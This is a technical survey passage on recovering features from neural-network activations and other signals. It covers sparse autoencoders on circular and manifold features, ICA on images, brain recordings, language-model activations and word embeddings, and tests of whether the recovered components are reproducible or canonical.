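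To rank the clusters automatically, they defined a multidimensional feature as irreducible if no rotation splits it into independent parts and it is not a mixture of parts that are never active together. To test the first condition, they rotated the axes of a plane through all angles and took the smallest mutual information between the two coordinates, the same quantity that ICA minimises. Here, the dependence that remains after the best rotation is the evidence that the plane holds one feature rather than two.

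The second condition depends on how many of the points lie close to some line. The three clusters on a triangle count as a mixture because a line can pass through two of them, whereas a line can pass through at most two of a heptagon's seven corners. The difference between a few alternatives and a circle is therefore a matter of degree, and Engels and colleagues acknowledge that this is true of their measures in general. Out of 1,000 GPT-2 clusters, those for days, months and years of the 20th century ranked 9th, 28th and 15th.

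A model might have a circle in its activations without using it in its computation. To test this, the researchers gave models 49 problems such as finding the day two days after Monday, and 144 similar problems about months. Mistral 7B solved 31 of the day problems and 125 of the month problems, and Llama 3 8B solved 29 and 143. GPT-2 solved only 8 and 10, so having a circle doesn't guarantee that a model can calculate with it.

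For the two larger models, they replaced a day's position on the circle with that of another day and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the entire layer with activations from a prompt about the other day. When they moved the point inside and outside the circle, the model's answer depended on the point's angle. In Mistral, a plane found by clustering SAE atoms worked nearly as well as one fitted to labeled activations.

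In ordinary text about days, the activations for the seven days of the week lie at the corners of a heptagon, with none in between. But when Engels and colleagues gave Mistral phrases for very early or very late on a given day, the activations moved towards the previous or the next day. So the model can also represent positions between the corners, which seven atoms, one for each day, would not capture.

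The search found few other circles. Engels and colleagues don't know whether such features are rare, have more than two dimensions, or are missed by their clustering method. Their plots of the circles also leave out the direction with the most variance, which tracks how strongly the feature is active. With that direction included, the points form something closer to a cone. This kind of variation in strength stopped the ReLU encoders from tiling.

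### Capture, shattering and dilution

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, replace the linear source model with an additive mixture of manifolds. A data point is a sum

x = m₁ + m₂ + …

with one term for each active feature, where each term is a point on that feature's manifold. If every manifold is a ray, this reduces to the usual sparse model. Each manifold lies in a subspace of k dimensions, which may be more than the number of quantities that vary. A circle has one angle but needs two dimensions.

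They say an SAE captures a manifold if the same group of at most k atoms reconstructs every point on it. Their theorem assumes that some k atoms span the manifold's subspace and that the largest absolute cosine between any two atoms in the dictionary is below 1/(2k − 1). If the SAE's reconstruction error on the manifold is at most λ, an idealised decoder captures the manifold with an error of order λ. The proof selects atoms with orthogonal matching pursuit instead of the SAE's trained encoder. This classical method adds one atom at a time to fit the part of the data point that earlier atoms haven't reconstructed.

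The theorem's conditions are strict. For a circle, k is 2 and the bound is 1/3, so all atoms must be at least 70.5 degrees apart. A tiling of eight atoms violates this because neighbours are only 45 degrees apart. The idealised decoder may also use negative coefficients, which an SAE with a ReLU cannot. Such an SAE needs at least three atoms to cover a circle centred on the origin, and even three evenly spaced atoms have an absolute cosine of 1/2, which exceeds the bound. The theorem describes what a good dictionary would achieve, but it gives no reason to expect training to find one.

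Bhalla and colleagues examined what training does find on artificial data with known manifolds. They used eight shapes, including circles, spheres, Möbius strips and line segments, with six versions of each. They placed these 48 manifolds in random subspaces of a 128-dimensional space, and each data point was the sum of points from four of them. The subspaces have 126 dimensions in total, so they could almost fit side by side, which makes this a fairly easy test. The SAEs had 512 atoms and between 3 and 25 active at a time. They behaved in three ways:

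- With few active atoms, they shattered the manifolds. Different stretches activated almost completely different atoms.
- At an intermediate number, they came closest to capture, with a small group of atoms spanning each subspace.
- With many active atoms, they diluted the manifolds. Several redundant atoms fired at every point, and the active set changed gradually along the manifold.

Capture was best with about four active atoms, which is surprisingly few because four active manifolds averaging 2.6 dimensions each should need ten or eleven. The groups of atoms were easiest to tell apart at 8 to 16 active atoms, which is closer to the expected number.

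The researchers took activations from layer 19 of the language model Llama-3.1-8B, varying one thing at a time in short sentences, such as the temperature, a person's age, the day or the year. Temperatures and ages lay along lines, days formed a circle, years formed a helix and colours formed a bowl-shaped surface. Moving an activation gradually from one value to the next along some of these manifolds changed the model's predictions smoothly, so the shapes matter to its behaviour.

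They then trained SAEs of five types on 500 million tokens, with 32,768 or 65,536 atoms. For each manifold, they selected atoms one by one, each time adding the atom that explained the most remaining variance. If the SAEs had captured the manifolds, the explained variance would have stopped rising at about k atoms, but it kept rising well beyond that. Single atoms reconstructed local stretches of a manifold, and many overlapped, so Bhalla and colleagues classify these SAEs as diluted.

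The atoms for years show that tiles need not be contiguous. Most SAEs had atoms that each fired on years with the same last digit, and others that carried information about the decade. The last digit of a year is a discrete property of the text, so an atom for it may be a reasonable feature, even though it describes position in time poorly.

### Recovering groups of atoms

Since a manifold's atoms are scattered through the dictionary, someone has to find out which ones belong together. Cosine similarity works for a dense tiling, but atoms on opposite sides of a circle point in opposite directions, and atoms that capture a subspace may be perpendicular. Bhalla and colleagues therefore use the pattern of firing. They set sᵢ to +1 if atom i is active and −1 if it is not, and fit an Ising model, which physicists developed for magnets:

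p(s) ∝ exp( Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ )

The first sum runs over pairs of atoms and the second over single atoms. The number hᵢ accounts for how often atom i fires. The coupling Jᵢⱼ is zero exactly when atoms i and j are independent given all the others, so two atoms that are related only through a third have zero coupling.

The signs of the couplings distinguish the three regimes. The couplings are mostly positive in a captured manifold, where the atoms are active together, and mostly negative in a shattered one, where they exclude each other. Dilution gives a mixture of both signs. Bhalla and colleagues group the atoms by the absolute size of the couplings, so that negative couplings count as links too.

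On the artificial data, this recovered the shapes of all eight types of manifold without labels. For Llama, they compared five similarity measures on nine atoms, three each for colours, days and temperature. The Ising couplings and a simpler measure, the probability that one atom fires given that another does, separated the three groups most clearly. Cosine similarity failed to separate them, but nine atoms are a small test, and Engels and colleagues found the weekday circle using cosine similarity, so it doesn't always fail.

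When applied to a whole SAE, the method found groups for temperature, colour and political bias, plus an unexpected one for the degree of uncertainty in scientific measurements. A strong negative coupling doesn't prove that two atoms tile the same manifold, because feature absorption, for example, also makes one atom inactive when another is active. Bhalla and colleagues call this kind of analysis a workaround until better methods exist.

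### Dictionaries of subspaces and regions

One such method, used in the block-sparse models of Fel and colleagues, groups the atoms into blocks of a fixed size b and penalizes the number of active blocks instead of active atoms. Once a block is active, using all of its dimensions adds no further penalty, so tiling a circle more finely no longer helps. Like the L1 penalty, the block penalty has a Bayesian interpretation, since it follows from a prior in which each block is independently either off or uniformly distributed over a ball.

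This prior has no preferred axes, so the method, like independent subspace analysis, recovers a subspace but not specific directions within it. Fel and colleagues use each block's principal components as axes, which is a convention for displaying the manifold.

The test used sums of four manifolds drawn from a set of 128, half of them single directions and half curved shapes. The table shows the share of each manifold's variance that one matched block recovered. For the ordinary SAE, the comparison used as many atoms as the manifold has dimensions in place of a block.

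| Method | Share of variance recovered |
|---|---|
| Least squares with the true subspaces | 0.99 |
| Three block-sparse methods | 0.93–0.97 |
| SMixAE, as published | 0.71 |
| SMixAE, with signed codes and block selection | 0.85 |
| TopK SAE | 0.53 |
| MFA, as published | 0.38 |
| MFA, with its subspaces added together | 0.88 |

Block sparsity succeeds here, as expected, because the data follow the model it assumes. The failure of MFA, a mixture of factor analysers, is more informative. MFA divides the space into regions, each with its own centre and low-dimensional subspace, and assumes that every data point comes from one region. This suits data with one active feature at a time, but not data that add several features together. If two circles are active together and each needs 16 tiles, an additive dictionary needs 32 atoms, while a dictionary of regions needs 256, one for every combination.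 Bhalla and colleagues similarly prove that when a dictionary's atoms are landmark points, they cover the combined manifold and generally lie away from the separate ones.

The true manifolds in real networks are unknown, so Fel and colleagues compare how many bits each method needs to describe the activations. Blocks save bits because one label identifies several atoms. Naming 16 active blocks out of 8,192 takes about 164 bits, while naming their 48 atoms individually, assuming three per block, would take about 497. On DINOv3, a vision model, the variant with perpendicular atoms in each block had its shortest descriptions at two to four dimensions per block. In another variant the best size was between one and three, which is weaker evidence against single directions. Blocks with up to 16 dimensions used only about three on average.

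A single 16-dimensional block also covered the whole curve manifold in InceptionV1, which individual neurons and SAE atoms divide into separate ranges of orientation. But the analyst still chooses b, and the method assumes that each manifold fits in a small linear subspace. Fel and colleagues expect that applying block sparsity directly to language would create another mismatch, because blocks ignore language's structure in time.

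### What a tiled code preserves

Bhalla and colleagues don't regard a tiled code as a failure to represent the manifold. If the reconstruction is accurate, the code must contain the geometry. For example, if two neighbouring atoms point at 0 and 45 degrees, a point on the unit circle at 15 degrees has coefficients of 0.71 and 0.37, and their ratio gives the angle exactly. A code with only one active atom per point loses this precision, but with a dictionary of 16 atoms its mean squared error is only 0.013.

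They also compared SAEs of different types and found that the directions of the atoms matched poorly, but the patterns of activation on a given manifold matched well. The SAEs were therefore much more consistent for the days of the week as a whole than for any particular weekday atom. A tiling may be adequate for classifying text or decoding a date.

Reading or changing one atom at a time causes problems. Labelling an atom "Tuesday" leaves out that its neighbours mean Monday and Wednesday. Adding an atom to the activation also doesn't move the activation along the circle. For example, adding a unit atom at 90 degrees to a point at 0 degrees on a unit circle gives a point at 45 degrees with a radius of 1.41. The larger radius might not matter in Mistral, since its answers about weekdays depended on the angle, but the activation would still turn only half as far as intended.

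## What ICA finds in images, brain recordings and language models

Real data can break several of ICA's assumptions at once, and the true sources are usually unknown, so the best evidence that a component is meaningful comes from information the algorithm didn't use, such as electrode positions or the words the component responds to. Such evidence exists for natural images, two kinds of brain recording and language models, although there is good reason to doubt that the sources are independent in any of the four.

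### Edge filters from natural images

In 1997 Anthony Bell and Terrence Sejnowski applied ICA to small patches of natural scenes and found that the components were edge filters, each responding to a boundary between light and dark at a particular position and angle. Many neurons in the primary visual cortex, called simple cells, respond similarly. Whitening alone doesn't generally produce such filters, so researchers suspected that simple cells are tuned to edges because this tuning removes redundancy from the image.

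If so, edge filters should remove much more dependence than other whitening filters do. Bethge (2006), in *Factorial coding of natural images*, measured this for patches from 2×2 to 16×16 pixels. All the decorrelating transforms removed the same amount of dependence to within 5%, and the extra gain from ICA was always below 2%.

Other studies had reported much larger gains, of about 20% for grey images and over 100% for colour. *Natural Image Coding in V1* (Eichhorn, Sinz and Bethge, 2009) therefore reanalysed the colour images behind the largest gain with an improved ICA algorithm. Its baseline was to whiten 7×7 patches and then apply a random rotation. The table shows how much dependence each step removed.

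| Dependence removed, bits per component | Colour | Grey |
|---|---|---|
| Random whitening, compared with raw pixels | 4.07 | 3.13 |
| Principal component analysis, compared with random whitening | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| ICA, compared with random whitening | 0.13 | 0.08 |

ICA's rotation accounts for only 3.2% of the total reduction in colour images and 2.4% in grey ones. These percentages are low partly because neighbouring pixels are so strongly correlated that any whitening produces a large reduction.

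The gain looks larger when compared with the filters' non-Gaussianity. On whitened data, a rotation that reduces the dependence between outputs raises the total non-Gaussianity of the individual outputs by the same amount (Cardoso's identity). The outputs of the randomly rotated filters were already roughly Laplace-shaped, with a non-Gaussianity of about 0.10 bits each. ICA raised this to about 0.24 bits for colour and 0.18 for grey. Edge filters are therefore unusual directions in the data, even though finding them removes little dependence.

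### How much dependence the edge filters leave

Eichhorn and colleagues also fitted a rival model in which the density of whitened patches depends only on their distance from the centre. All rotations of the filters fit equally well under this model, so it does not favour edge filters. It has two parameters, which describe the distribution of the distance, whereas they count 10,440 for ICA on colour patches.

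The spherical model predicted new patches better than ICA did. Compared with random whitening, ICA raised the average log-likelihood by 0.16 bits per component for colour patches and 0.09 for grey ones, while the spherical model raised it by 0.28 and 0.29.

The spherical model beats ICA by 0.20 bits per component on grey images, so the ICA model must be at least 0.20 bits per component from the true distribution. The fitted distributions of the individual ICA outputs were accurate, so nearly all of this error must be dependence between outputs. ICA's rotation therefore left at least twice as much dependence as it removed.

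Eichhorn and colleagues confirmed that the outputs are dependent with a shuffling test. They shuffled each ICA component's values separately across patches, which keeps the component's distribution but destroys any dependence on the others. They then converted the shuffled data into the outputs of random filters. If the components had been independent, shuffling would not have changed the distribution of these outputs, but their non-Gaussianity fell from about 0.1 bits to 0.001. A sum of many independent variables is nearly Gaussian, so the random filters' heavy tails before shuffling must have come from components that are large in the same patches.

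### Near-elliptical statistics and radial Gaussianization

Lyu and Simoncelli (2009), in *Nonlinear Extraction of Independent Components of Natural Images Using Radial Gaussianization*, attribute the small gain to the shape of the distribution. When they plotted the outputs of neighbouring filters against each other, the contours of equal density were roughly ellipses. Whitening turns ellipses into circles, and no rotation can reduce the dependence in a circular distribution. Sources that share a fluctuating scale produce this shape if they are otherwise Gaussian, and images have something like a shared scale. Where one filter responds strongly, its neighbours tend to respond strongly too, with either sign.

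Removing this dependence requires a nonlinear step, which they call radial Gaussianization:

1. Whiten the data, and measure the distance r of each point from the centre.
2. Find the rank of r among all the distances.
3. Move the point along the same direction to the distance that has this rank in Gaussian data of the same dimension.

For example, half of all points from a two-dimensional standard Gaussian lie within 1.18 of the centre, so a data point at the median distance moves to a distance of 1.18. If the whitened data are spherically symmetric, the result is exactly Gaussian and its coordinates are independent.

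Lyu and Simoncelli tested radial Gaussianization on pairs of pixels from filtered images. For nearby pixels, principal component analysis removed about 20% of the mutual information, and ICA removed no more than that. Radial Gaussianization removed nearly all of it for pairs less than 16 pixels apart. Distant pixels were already almost independent, and radial Gaussianization could make them more dependent because it rescales both values by a factor that depends on both.

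The advantage also shrank as the blocks grew from 3×3 to 15×15. An elliptical model therefore describes small neighbourhoods well, but not whole images. Even within blocks, kurtosis varied between directions slightly more than it would in perfectly spherical data.

The edge filters must reflect this slight departure from a spherical distribution. If whitened patches were exactly spherical, every rotation would fit equally well and ICA would return different filters on every run, but studies reliably find edge filters. Lyu and Simoncelli also mention preliminary evidence that ICA and sparse coding can still produce oriented filters after radial Gaussianization. The edges appear to be a real but small part of the statistical structure, and the shared scale is a larger part that ICA can't remove.

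The resemblance between ICA's edge filters and simple cells is evidence that edges matter to vision, but it doesn't show that removing redundancy is the reason. Edge filters are a poor choice for compressing images. Eichhorn and colleagues found that principal component analysis (PCA) needed up to one bit per component less than ICA for the same reconstruction error. PCA's directions are perpendicular in the original pixel space, so rounding the coefficients adds less error to the reconstructed image.

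People don't perceive the components as independent either. In *The Independent Components of Natural Images are Perceptually Dependent*, Bethge, Wiecki and Wichmann asked subjects to predict missing coefficients in image patches. The dependencies subjects could exploit were significantly stronger between ICA coefficients than between coefficients in the discrete cosine basis, a fixed set of wave patterns.

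### The dispute over functional MRI

Functional MRI records changes in blood oxygenation at many thousands of points in the brain, called voxels. Researchers usually apply ICA so that each source is a map of the brain, with a time course giving the map's strength in each scan. Independence means that a voxel's value in one map carries no information about its value in another. There is little reason to expect exact independence, since many brain regions take part in several activities.

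Ingrid Daubechies and colleagues argued in *Independent component analysis for brain fMRI does not select for independence* (2009) that Infomax and FastICA work on fMRI data because they are good at finding sparse components. They tested the algorithms on artificial maps in which the voxels of an active region followed a different distribution from the background. They varied sparsity and dependence separately by changing the regions. The algorithms separated some sparse maps that were dependent and failed on some independent maps that were not sparse.

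Vince Calhoun and colleagues replied in *Independent Component Analysis for Brain fMRI Does Indeed Select for Maximal Independence* (2013). They argued that the synthetic experiments do not prove the claim, and that the algorithms do what they were designed to do.

A simplified version of the artificial maps helps to judge the dispute. Suppose that each map equals 1 in an active region and 0 elsewhere, that the region covers a share p of the brain, and that two such maps are independent. Infomax with ψ = tanh can settle on the true maps only if

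E[ψ′(s)] − E[sψ(s)]

is positive, where s is the standardised map. This quantity is about +0.41 when the region covers 10% of the brain and −0.16 when it covers 30%, and it changes sign near 23%. Infomax therefore fails on large regions, as it does on uniform sources, even though the maps are exactly independent.

Now suppose the two regions each cover 10% of the brain and never overlap. The maps are sparse and dependent, since an active voxel in one is always inactive in the other. But their mutual information is only 0.011 nats, compared with 0.325 nats for the entropy of a single map. Their correlation is −0.11, so after whitening, two perpendicular directions can each come within about 3 degrees of a different map. Because such small regions are nearly independent, separating them doesn't show that an algorithm favours sparsity over independence.

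Daubechies and colleagues were right that the success of standard Infomax depends on heavy tails, which sparse maps have, but their broader claim about ICA doesn't follow. For two uniform sources, the sparsest rotation gives equal mixtures of them, whereas an ICA algorithm that maximises squared kurtosis returns the sources. Calhoun and colleagues were right that ICA is designed to look for maximally independent maps, but it can do so even when the brain has no independent ones.

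Synthetic data can't settle which description fits real brain networks. Information the algorithm doesn't use is better evidence. Ordinary ICA on brain maps ignores the order of the scans and the positions of the voxels. If a component's time course follows the person's task, or its map matches a known anatomical area, the component probably reflects something real, whether the algorithm found it through independence or sparsity.

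### EEG components and dipoles

An electroencephalogram (EEG) records voltages at electrodes on the scalp. Currents in the brain spread through the head almost instantly, and their voltages add, so the linear model x = As has a physical basis. The assumption that the sources are independent is doubtful, because brain areas influence each other.

The mixing also makes it possible to test whether ICA has isolated a single patch of cortex. A small patch active in synchrony produces nearly the same scalp voltages as a current dipole, a tiny source of current with a position and a direction. If ICA isolates such a patch, the corresponding column of the mixing matrix should look like a dipole's scalp map. The column for an equal mixture of two distant patches usually won't. ICA doesn't use the electrode positions, so it can't optimize for dipole-like maps.

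Arnaud Delorme and colleagues carried out this test in *Independent EEG Sources Are Dipolar* (2012). They applied 22 algorithms to thirteen 71-channel recordings. They measured how much each algorithm reduced the mutual information between channels, and how many of its components had scalp maps that a single dipole could closely reproduce. Principal component analysis did worst, and likelihood-based ICA methods such as AMICA, which adapts its source densities, did best. Across 18 of the algorithms, the average number of dipole-like maps rose linearly with the reduction in mutual information.

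Principal component analysis is at a disadvantage because it forces the scalp maps to be perpendicular, and the maps of real dipoles needn't be. But this can't explain the differences among the ICA algorithms, which don't have that restriction. The trend is good evidence that less dependent components tend to be better separated. A dipole-like map shows that a component's signal probably comes from one compact area. It doesn't prove that the component is a separate cause, because that area may be responding to activity elsewhere.

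ICA can work on brain recordings even when the sources aren't independent. The activity of different brain areas may grow stronger and weaker together, for example as a person becomes drowsy. Ribot and colleagues note that in models of this kind, where only the strengths are linked, the sources are still pairwise mean independent. The correct scalp maps can therefore remain a solution for ICA.

### Fitting ICA to language-model activations

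Language models have neither a physical mixing process nor known sources. In *ICA Lens*, Liu and Han (2026) ask how much interpretable structure ICA finds in them without training a sparse autoencoder. They took one million residual-stream activations from each layer of GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base. The residual stream is the vector for each token that every layer reads and adds to. They also analysed the models' token embeddings, the fixed vectors that represent words and word fragments before the model processes any context.

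Standard FastICA often failed to converge on these data. A few activation vectors are far longer than the rest and can dominate the fit, so Liu and Han first divided each vector by its length. This row normalisation, like radial Gaussianization, changes a vector's length but keeps its direction. It differs in that it gives all vectors the same length and is applied before whitening.

FastICA normally stops when every component has converged. As a fallback, Liu and Han accepted a layer when 95% of its components had converged, and flagged the rest as unstable. The table shows how many of GPT-2's 12 layers passed.

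| Activations per layer | Strict rule, raw | Strict rule, normalised | With fallback, raw | With fallback, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 | 9 | 2 | 9 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| 100,000 | 7 | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| 1,000,000 | 2 | 8 | 6 | 10 |

If a layer failed both rules, they halved the number of components and tried again, down to a minimum of 16. Many layers converged with as many components as dimensions, while others needed fewer.

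Convergence doesn't show that the components are reliable. GPT-2's activations have 768 dimensions, so 1,000 activations are barely more than one per dimension. With so few samples, ICA tends to return spikes that reflect individual data points, yet it still converged on nine layers. ICA can also fail to converge for reasons that aren't numerical. If a layer contains circular features, such as the circle of weekdays, many pairs of axes in the circle's plane are almost equally good, and the algorithm may drift between them. Liu and Han don't investigate whether this happens.

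### Kurtosis and context length

Liu and Han found that in all three models, ICA directions had the highest excess kurtosis, followed by the decoder directions of public SAEs, and random directions were close to Gaussian.

ICA searches for non-Gaussian directions, so finding that its directions are more non-Gaussian than those of SAEs mainly confirms that the search worked. The comparison also puts SAEs at a disadvantage, because Liu and Han used detecting directions for ICA but decoder directions for SAEs. A decoder direction describes what an atom adds to an activation, and it isn't necessarily the best direction for detecting whether the atom is active. SAE directions are still clearly non-Gaussian, which is more informative because SAEs weren't trained to make them so.

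Random projections of the normalised activations lack the heavy tails that even random filters produce on natural images, so they show no sign of a strongly fluctuating shared scale. The components could still depend on each other, because most projections of high-dimensional data are nearly Gaussian even when the coordinates are dependent.

One GPT-2 component responds to the word "after" and has an excess kurtosis of 298. By the two-cluster formula, an on-off feature has this kurtosis if it is on for about one token in 300. High kurtosis may therefore mean only that a feature is rare, or that the tokens of one word form a small cluster.

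Liu and Han measured how much context each component depends on. They took the examples that activated it most strongly, typically about 20, and kept only the last token of the preceding text, then the last two, and so on up to 11, until the component was again among the 15 strongest with the correct sign. They call the average length required the effective receptive field.

Components with high kurtosis tend to respond to single tokens or short phrases, and the rank correlation between kurtosis and context length was between −0.41 and −0.50 in the three models. Early layers mostly contained components that depend on a single token, while those that needed the most context were often most common in the middle layers. Liu and Han suggest that the link between high kurtosis and short context explains an earlier finding that high-kurtosis features are easier to interpret, because a reader can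 see the cause of the activation in the top examples. The link also suggests that ICA is biased toward short-context features. Since it looks for non-Gaussian directions, we should expect it to find features of individual words more easily than features of a whole passage.

### Can people interpret the components?

Expert annotators audited 150 randomly chosen components, 50 from each model. For each component, they looked at its top examples, proposed a label and tested the label with new prompts. They found labels for 142 components and were highly confident in 127 of them. Most labels described words or short phrases, but others described topics, sentence structure or repetition earlier in the text.

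Test prompts show that some labels are quite specific. A GPT-2 component that Liu and Han label "gaming language" scored 21.5 on "before" in a sentence about fighting a dragon in a video game, but only 0.2 on the same word in a similar sentence about leaving before dinner. The component for "after" scored about 22 in absolute value on that word and about 1 on "when" in its place.

A second expert then tested the 127 high-confidence labels by writing new prompts, some that should activate the component and some that should not. The expert judged 121 labels supported and 6 partly supported. This second audit is useful evidence because a wrong label could have failed it, although the expert had seen the original labels before writing the prompts.

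The audit covered only ICA components, so we don't know how many random directions or SAE atoms the same annotators would have labeled. Very low kurtosis seems to go with poor labels. Four of the audited components from GPT-2 and Gemma had an excess kurtosis below 1. The annotators gave two of these a low-confidence label and found no clear label for the other two. But they also found no clear label for a component with a kurtosis of 75.

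### Benchmarks and overlap with sparse autoencoders

Liu and Han also used two tests from SAEBench, a set of benchmarks for sparse autoencoders (SAEs). In sparse probing, a classifier tries to detect a concept, such as whether an article is world news, from only a few components or atoms. ICA was competitive with public SAEs and consistently better than principal component analysis. When ICA keeps every dimension, its components are a rotation of the whitened principal components, so both sets of components contain the same information apart from the row normalisation. Most of ICA's advantage must therefore come from its choice of rotation. That choice made little difference to the total dependence removed in image patches, but here it clearly affects how many components are needed to detect a concept.

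The other test removes the components most closely related to one concept and measures whether this harms the classifier for that concept more than the classifiers for other concepts. ICA did better than the public SAEs when the test removed a small or medium number of components. With larger numbers, the SAEs matched ICA and sometimes did better, as expected from their much larger dictionaries. Liu and Han warn that this test is sensitive to its settings.

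To see whether the two methods find the same directions, they matched each ICA component to the SAE atom with the highest absolute cosine similarity to it. The table shows the components from the audit with the lowest, median and highest similarity.

| Model | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.09 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B Base | 0.08 | 0.42 | 0.68 |

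Among 16,384 random directions in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304-dimensional space, we would expect the closest to any given direction to have an absolute cosine of about 0.09. The worst match in Gemma is therefore no better than chance, while the median is far above it. But a cosine of 0.43 means the nearest atom accounts for less than a fifth of the ICA direction's squared length.

The nearest SAE atom was active on the text that most activated the ICA component, except in the examples with the lowest cosines. The two methods therefore share some features, but most components don't have an exact counterpart. A moderate cosine could mean that several SAE atoms divide up one ICA component, as they do when they tile a manifold, or that ICA has combined several features that the SAE separates. Comparing each component with a single atom can't distinguish these cases.

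Liu and Han don't measure how much dependence remains between the components, so their results can't show whether the independent-source model is a good approximation for activations. Their examples suggest that some dependence remains. In layer 8 of GPT-2, the word "bank" in a sentence about depositing a check strongly activated both a component for finance and one for currency symbols. These two components are presumably active together more often than chance would predict.

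### Dependence between components of word embeddings

Researchers have studied this remaining dependence in word embeddings, which represent each word by a fixed vector. In *Discovering universal geometry in embeddings with ICA* (2023), Hiroaki Yamagiwa, Momose Oyama and Hidetoshi Shimodaira found that ICA gives interpretable axes and that each word combines a few of them. They also matched many axes between languages and between embedding methods. These matches are evidence from outside the algorithm, because ICA analysed each set of embeddings without knowing which words were translations of each other.

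The same researchers returned to the independence assumption in *Understanding Higher-Order Correlations Among Semantic Components in Embeddings* (2024). For each pair of components they calculated

E[sᵢ²sⱼ²]

which equals 1 if the components are independent, and is higher if they tend to be large for the same words. It is the cross-cumulant plus one. When the value was high, the two components had related meanings, and many words shared both. The dependence that ICA could not remove was therefore meaningful too. The researchers used it to draw a tree that connects components with related meanings.

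ICA can only leave a limited amount of this dependence, at least if it maximises the sum of squared kurtoses. Suppose that two components are each active for a share p of words, with p below one third, that they have random signs and constant strength when active, and that a share q of each component's active words also activates the other. Then

excess kurtosis = 1/p − 3
cross-cumulant = q/p − 1

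Rotating the axes by 45 degrees increases the kurtosis when the cross-cumulant is more than a third of the excess kurtosis. Substituting the two expressions gives the condition q > 1/3, regardless of p.

If fewer than a third of the words that activate one component also activate the other, ICA returns the two components, and their relationship is visible in E[sᵢ²sⱼ²], which can reach about 17 for components active on 2% of words. If the overlap is larger, ICA returns their sum and difference. The most closely related features may therefore never appear as separate components, so a list of strongly dependent pairs would leave them out. The threshold would be different for other contrasts, and this analysis assumes random signs, which real features often don't have.

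## Whether the recovered features are canonical

Many of the axes that ICA finds in word embeddings recur from language to language, but a different contrast could replace two related axes with their sum and difference. A feature is canonical if the data or the system fixes it and the analyst's choices don't. In practice, people use the word for at least four properties:

- Unique optimum: a stated objective has a single best solution, up to order, sign and scale.
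- Reproducible: new samples and new random starts lead to the same solution.
- Robust: other reasonable objectives and dictionary sizes lead to the same solution.
- Used by the system: the features match variables that the system itself computes with.

Even when the optimum is unique, different runs of the same algorithm can return different solutions. For the two sources that share a fluctuating scale, suppose m, the fourth moment of the scale, is 2.5. The sum of squared kurtoses then has its highest peak, 8, along the sum and difference of the sources, and a lower peak, 0.5, along the sources themselves. A hill-climbing search ends at the lower peak if it starts within 13 degrees of the sources, as about 30% of random starts do.

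A reproducible solution can still depend on the size of the dictionary. When feature B never occurs without feature A, fitting a single atom without a penalty gives A + 0.30B from almost any starting point. With two atoms and a sparsity penalty, the best dictionary instead has one atom along A and another along A + B.

A network need not use the features that several methods recover. Suppose a small network copies two independent Laplace inputs, s₁ and s₂, into two hidden units, and its next layer uses only s₁ + s₂. ICA with kurtosis, ICA with log-cosh and sparse coding with two atoms all return s₁ and s₂ rather than their sum, which is as close to Gaussian as any direction in the plane.

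### Repeated runs of ICA

The standard test of reproducibility for ICA is Icasso, which Johan Himberg and colleagues described in 2004. *Using Independent Component Analysis to detect exoplanet reflection spectrum from composite spectra* (2019) explains that Icasso runs FastICA many times, from different random starts or on bootstrap samples, which are drawn from the data with replacement. It then clusters the components from all the runs by their absolute correlation. A compact cluster that lies far from the others indicates a reliable component.

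Each cluster gets a stability index:

I_q = average |r| within the cluster − average |r| between its members and all other components

where r is the correlation between two components. *Determining the optimal number of independent components for reproducible transcriptomic data analysis* calculates the index from 100 runs and uses its average to choose how many components to extract. A common threshold in brain imaging is 0.8, according to *Data-driven analysis of kappa opioid receptor binding in major depressive disorder*.

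Even arbitrary axes can reach this threshold. Suppose ICA returns 50 components, of which 48 are the same in every run. The other two are perpendicular axes in the plane of a circle, at a new random angle each time. If the clustering divides the possible directions into two quarter-turns, two members of the same cluster have an average absolute correlation of 8/π², or 0.81. Nearly all components outside the cluster are uncorrelated with it, so the second term only lowers the index to 0.80. If the two axes were the only components, the index would be 0.35.

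Random starts test whether the algorithm converges to the same components, while bootstrap samples test whether those components persist when the data change. A single extreme observation can produce a spike component from every start, but about 37% of bootstrap samples omit that observation. *MetICA*, a method for mass-spectrometry data, therefore assesses convergence over 800 FastICA runs separately from stability across samples. What a stability test measures also depends on what is resampled. *Stable Meta-Networks, Noise, and Artifacts in the Human Connectome* resampled its 1,084 subjects, which tests whether a component depends on particular people.

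Icasso lets the user choose the number of clusters and does not require each cluster to contain one component from each run (*A simple and objective method for reproducible resting state network (RSN) detection*, 2011). *Comparing the reliability of different ICA algorithms for fMRI analysis* uses the second property to test reliability, by counting the clusters whose size differs from the number of runs. On recordings made during sensory stimulation, Infomax had none, FastICA had 21 and COMBI had 48.

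Infomax was thus the most reliable of the algorithms on this measure, but a reliable answer can still be wrong. On the two uniform sources in the microphone example, Infomax would just as reliably return equal mixtures of the voices. The weekday axes that depend on how common Mondays are would also pass the test.

### Remaining dependence

*Estimating Mutual Information* (Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger) proposes two further tests. The first measures how much mutual information remains between each pair of components. The second measures how much that information varies as the pair is rotated, which shows whether the data favour any particular axes. The table gives exact values for four simple cases.

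| Whitened data in two dimensions | Lowest mutual information at any angle (nats) | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Two independent uniform sources | 0 | 0.31 |
| Points spread evenly over a triangle | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| Points spread evenly over a disc | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Gaussian noise | 0 | 0 |

Only the uniform sources have axes that are both preferred and independent. The triangle lacks independent axes, Gaussian noise lacks preferred ones, and the disc lacks both.

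Kraskov and colleagues applied the tests to five seconds of heartbeat recordings from eight electrodes on a pregnant woman. JADE returned three components that were dominated by the mother's heartbeat and strongly dependent on each other. To find out whether JADE had failed or the model was wrong, they rotated pairs of components to reduce the dependence further. Their estimate of the total mutual information fell from 1.78 to 1.16 nats, and most of the noise moved out of the first two components. But these two remained strongly dependent, which rules out a linear mixture of independent sources. Kraskov and colleagues had expected this, because an oscillating system involves at least two dependent variables.

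The two heartbeat components were also clearly distinct from the rest, while several noisy components could rotate among themselves with little effect. Frank Meinecke and colleagues had analysed the same recording in 2002 by resampling the data and measuring how far pairs of components rotate into each other. Kraskov and colleagues found that the two approaches agreed well.

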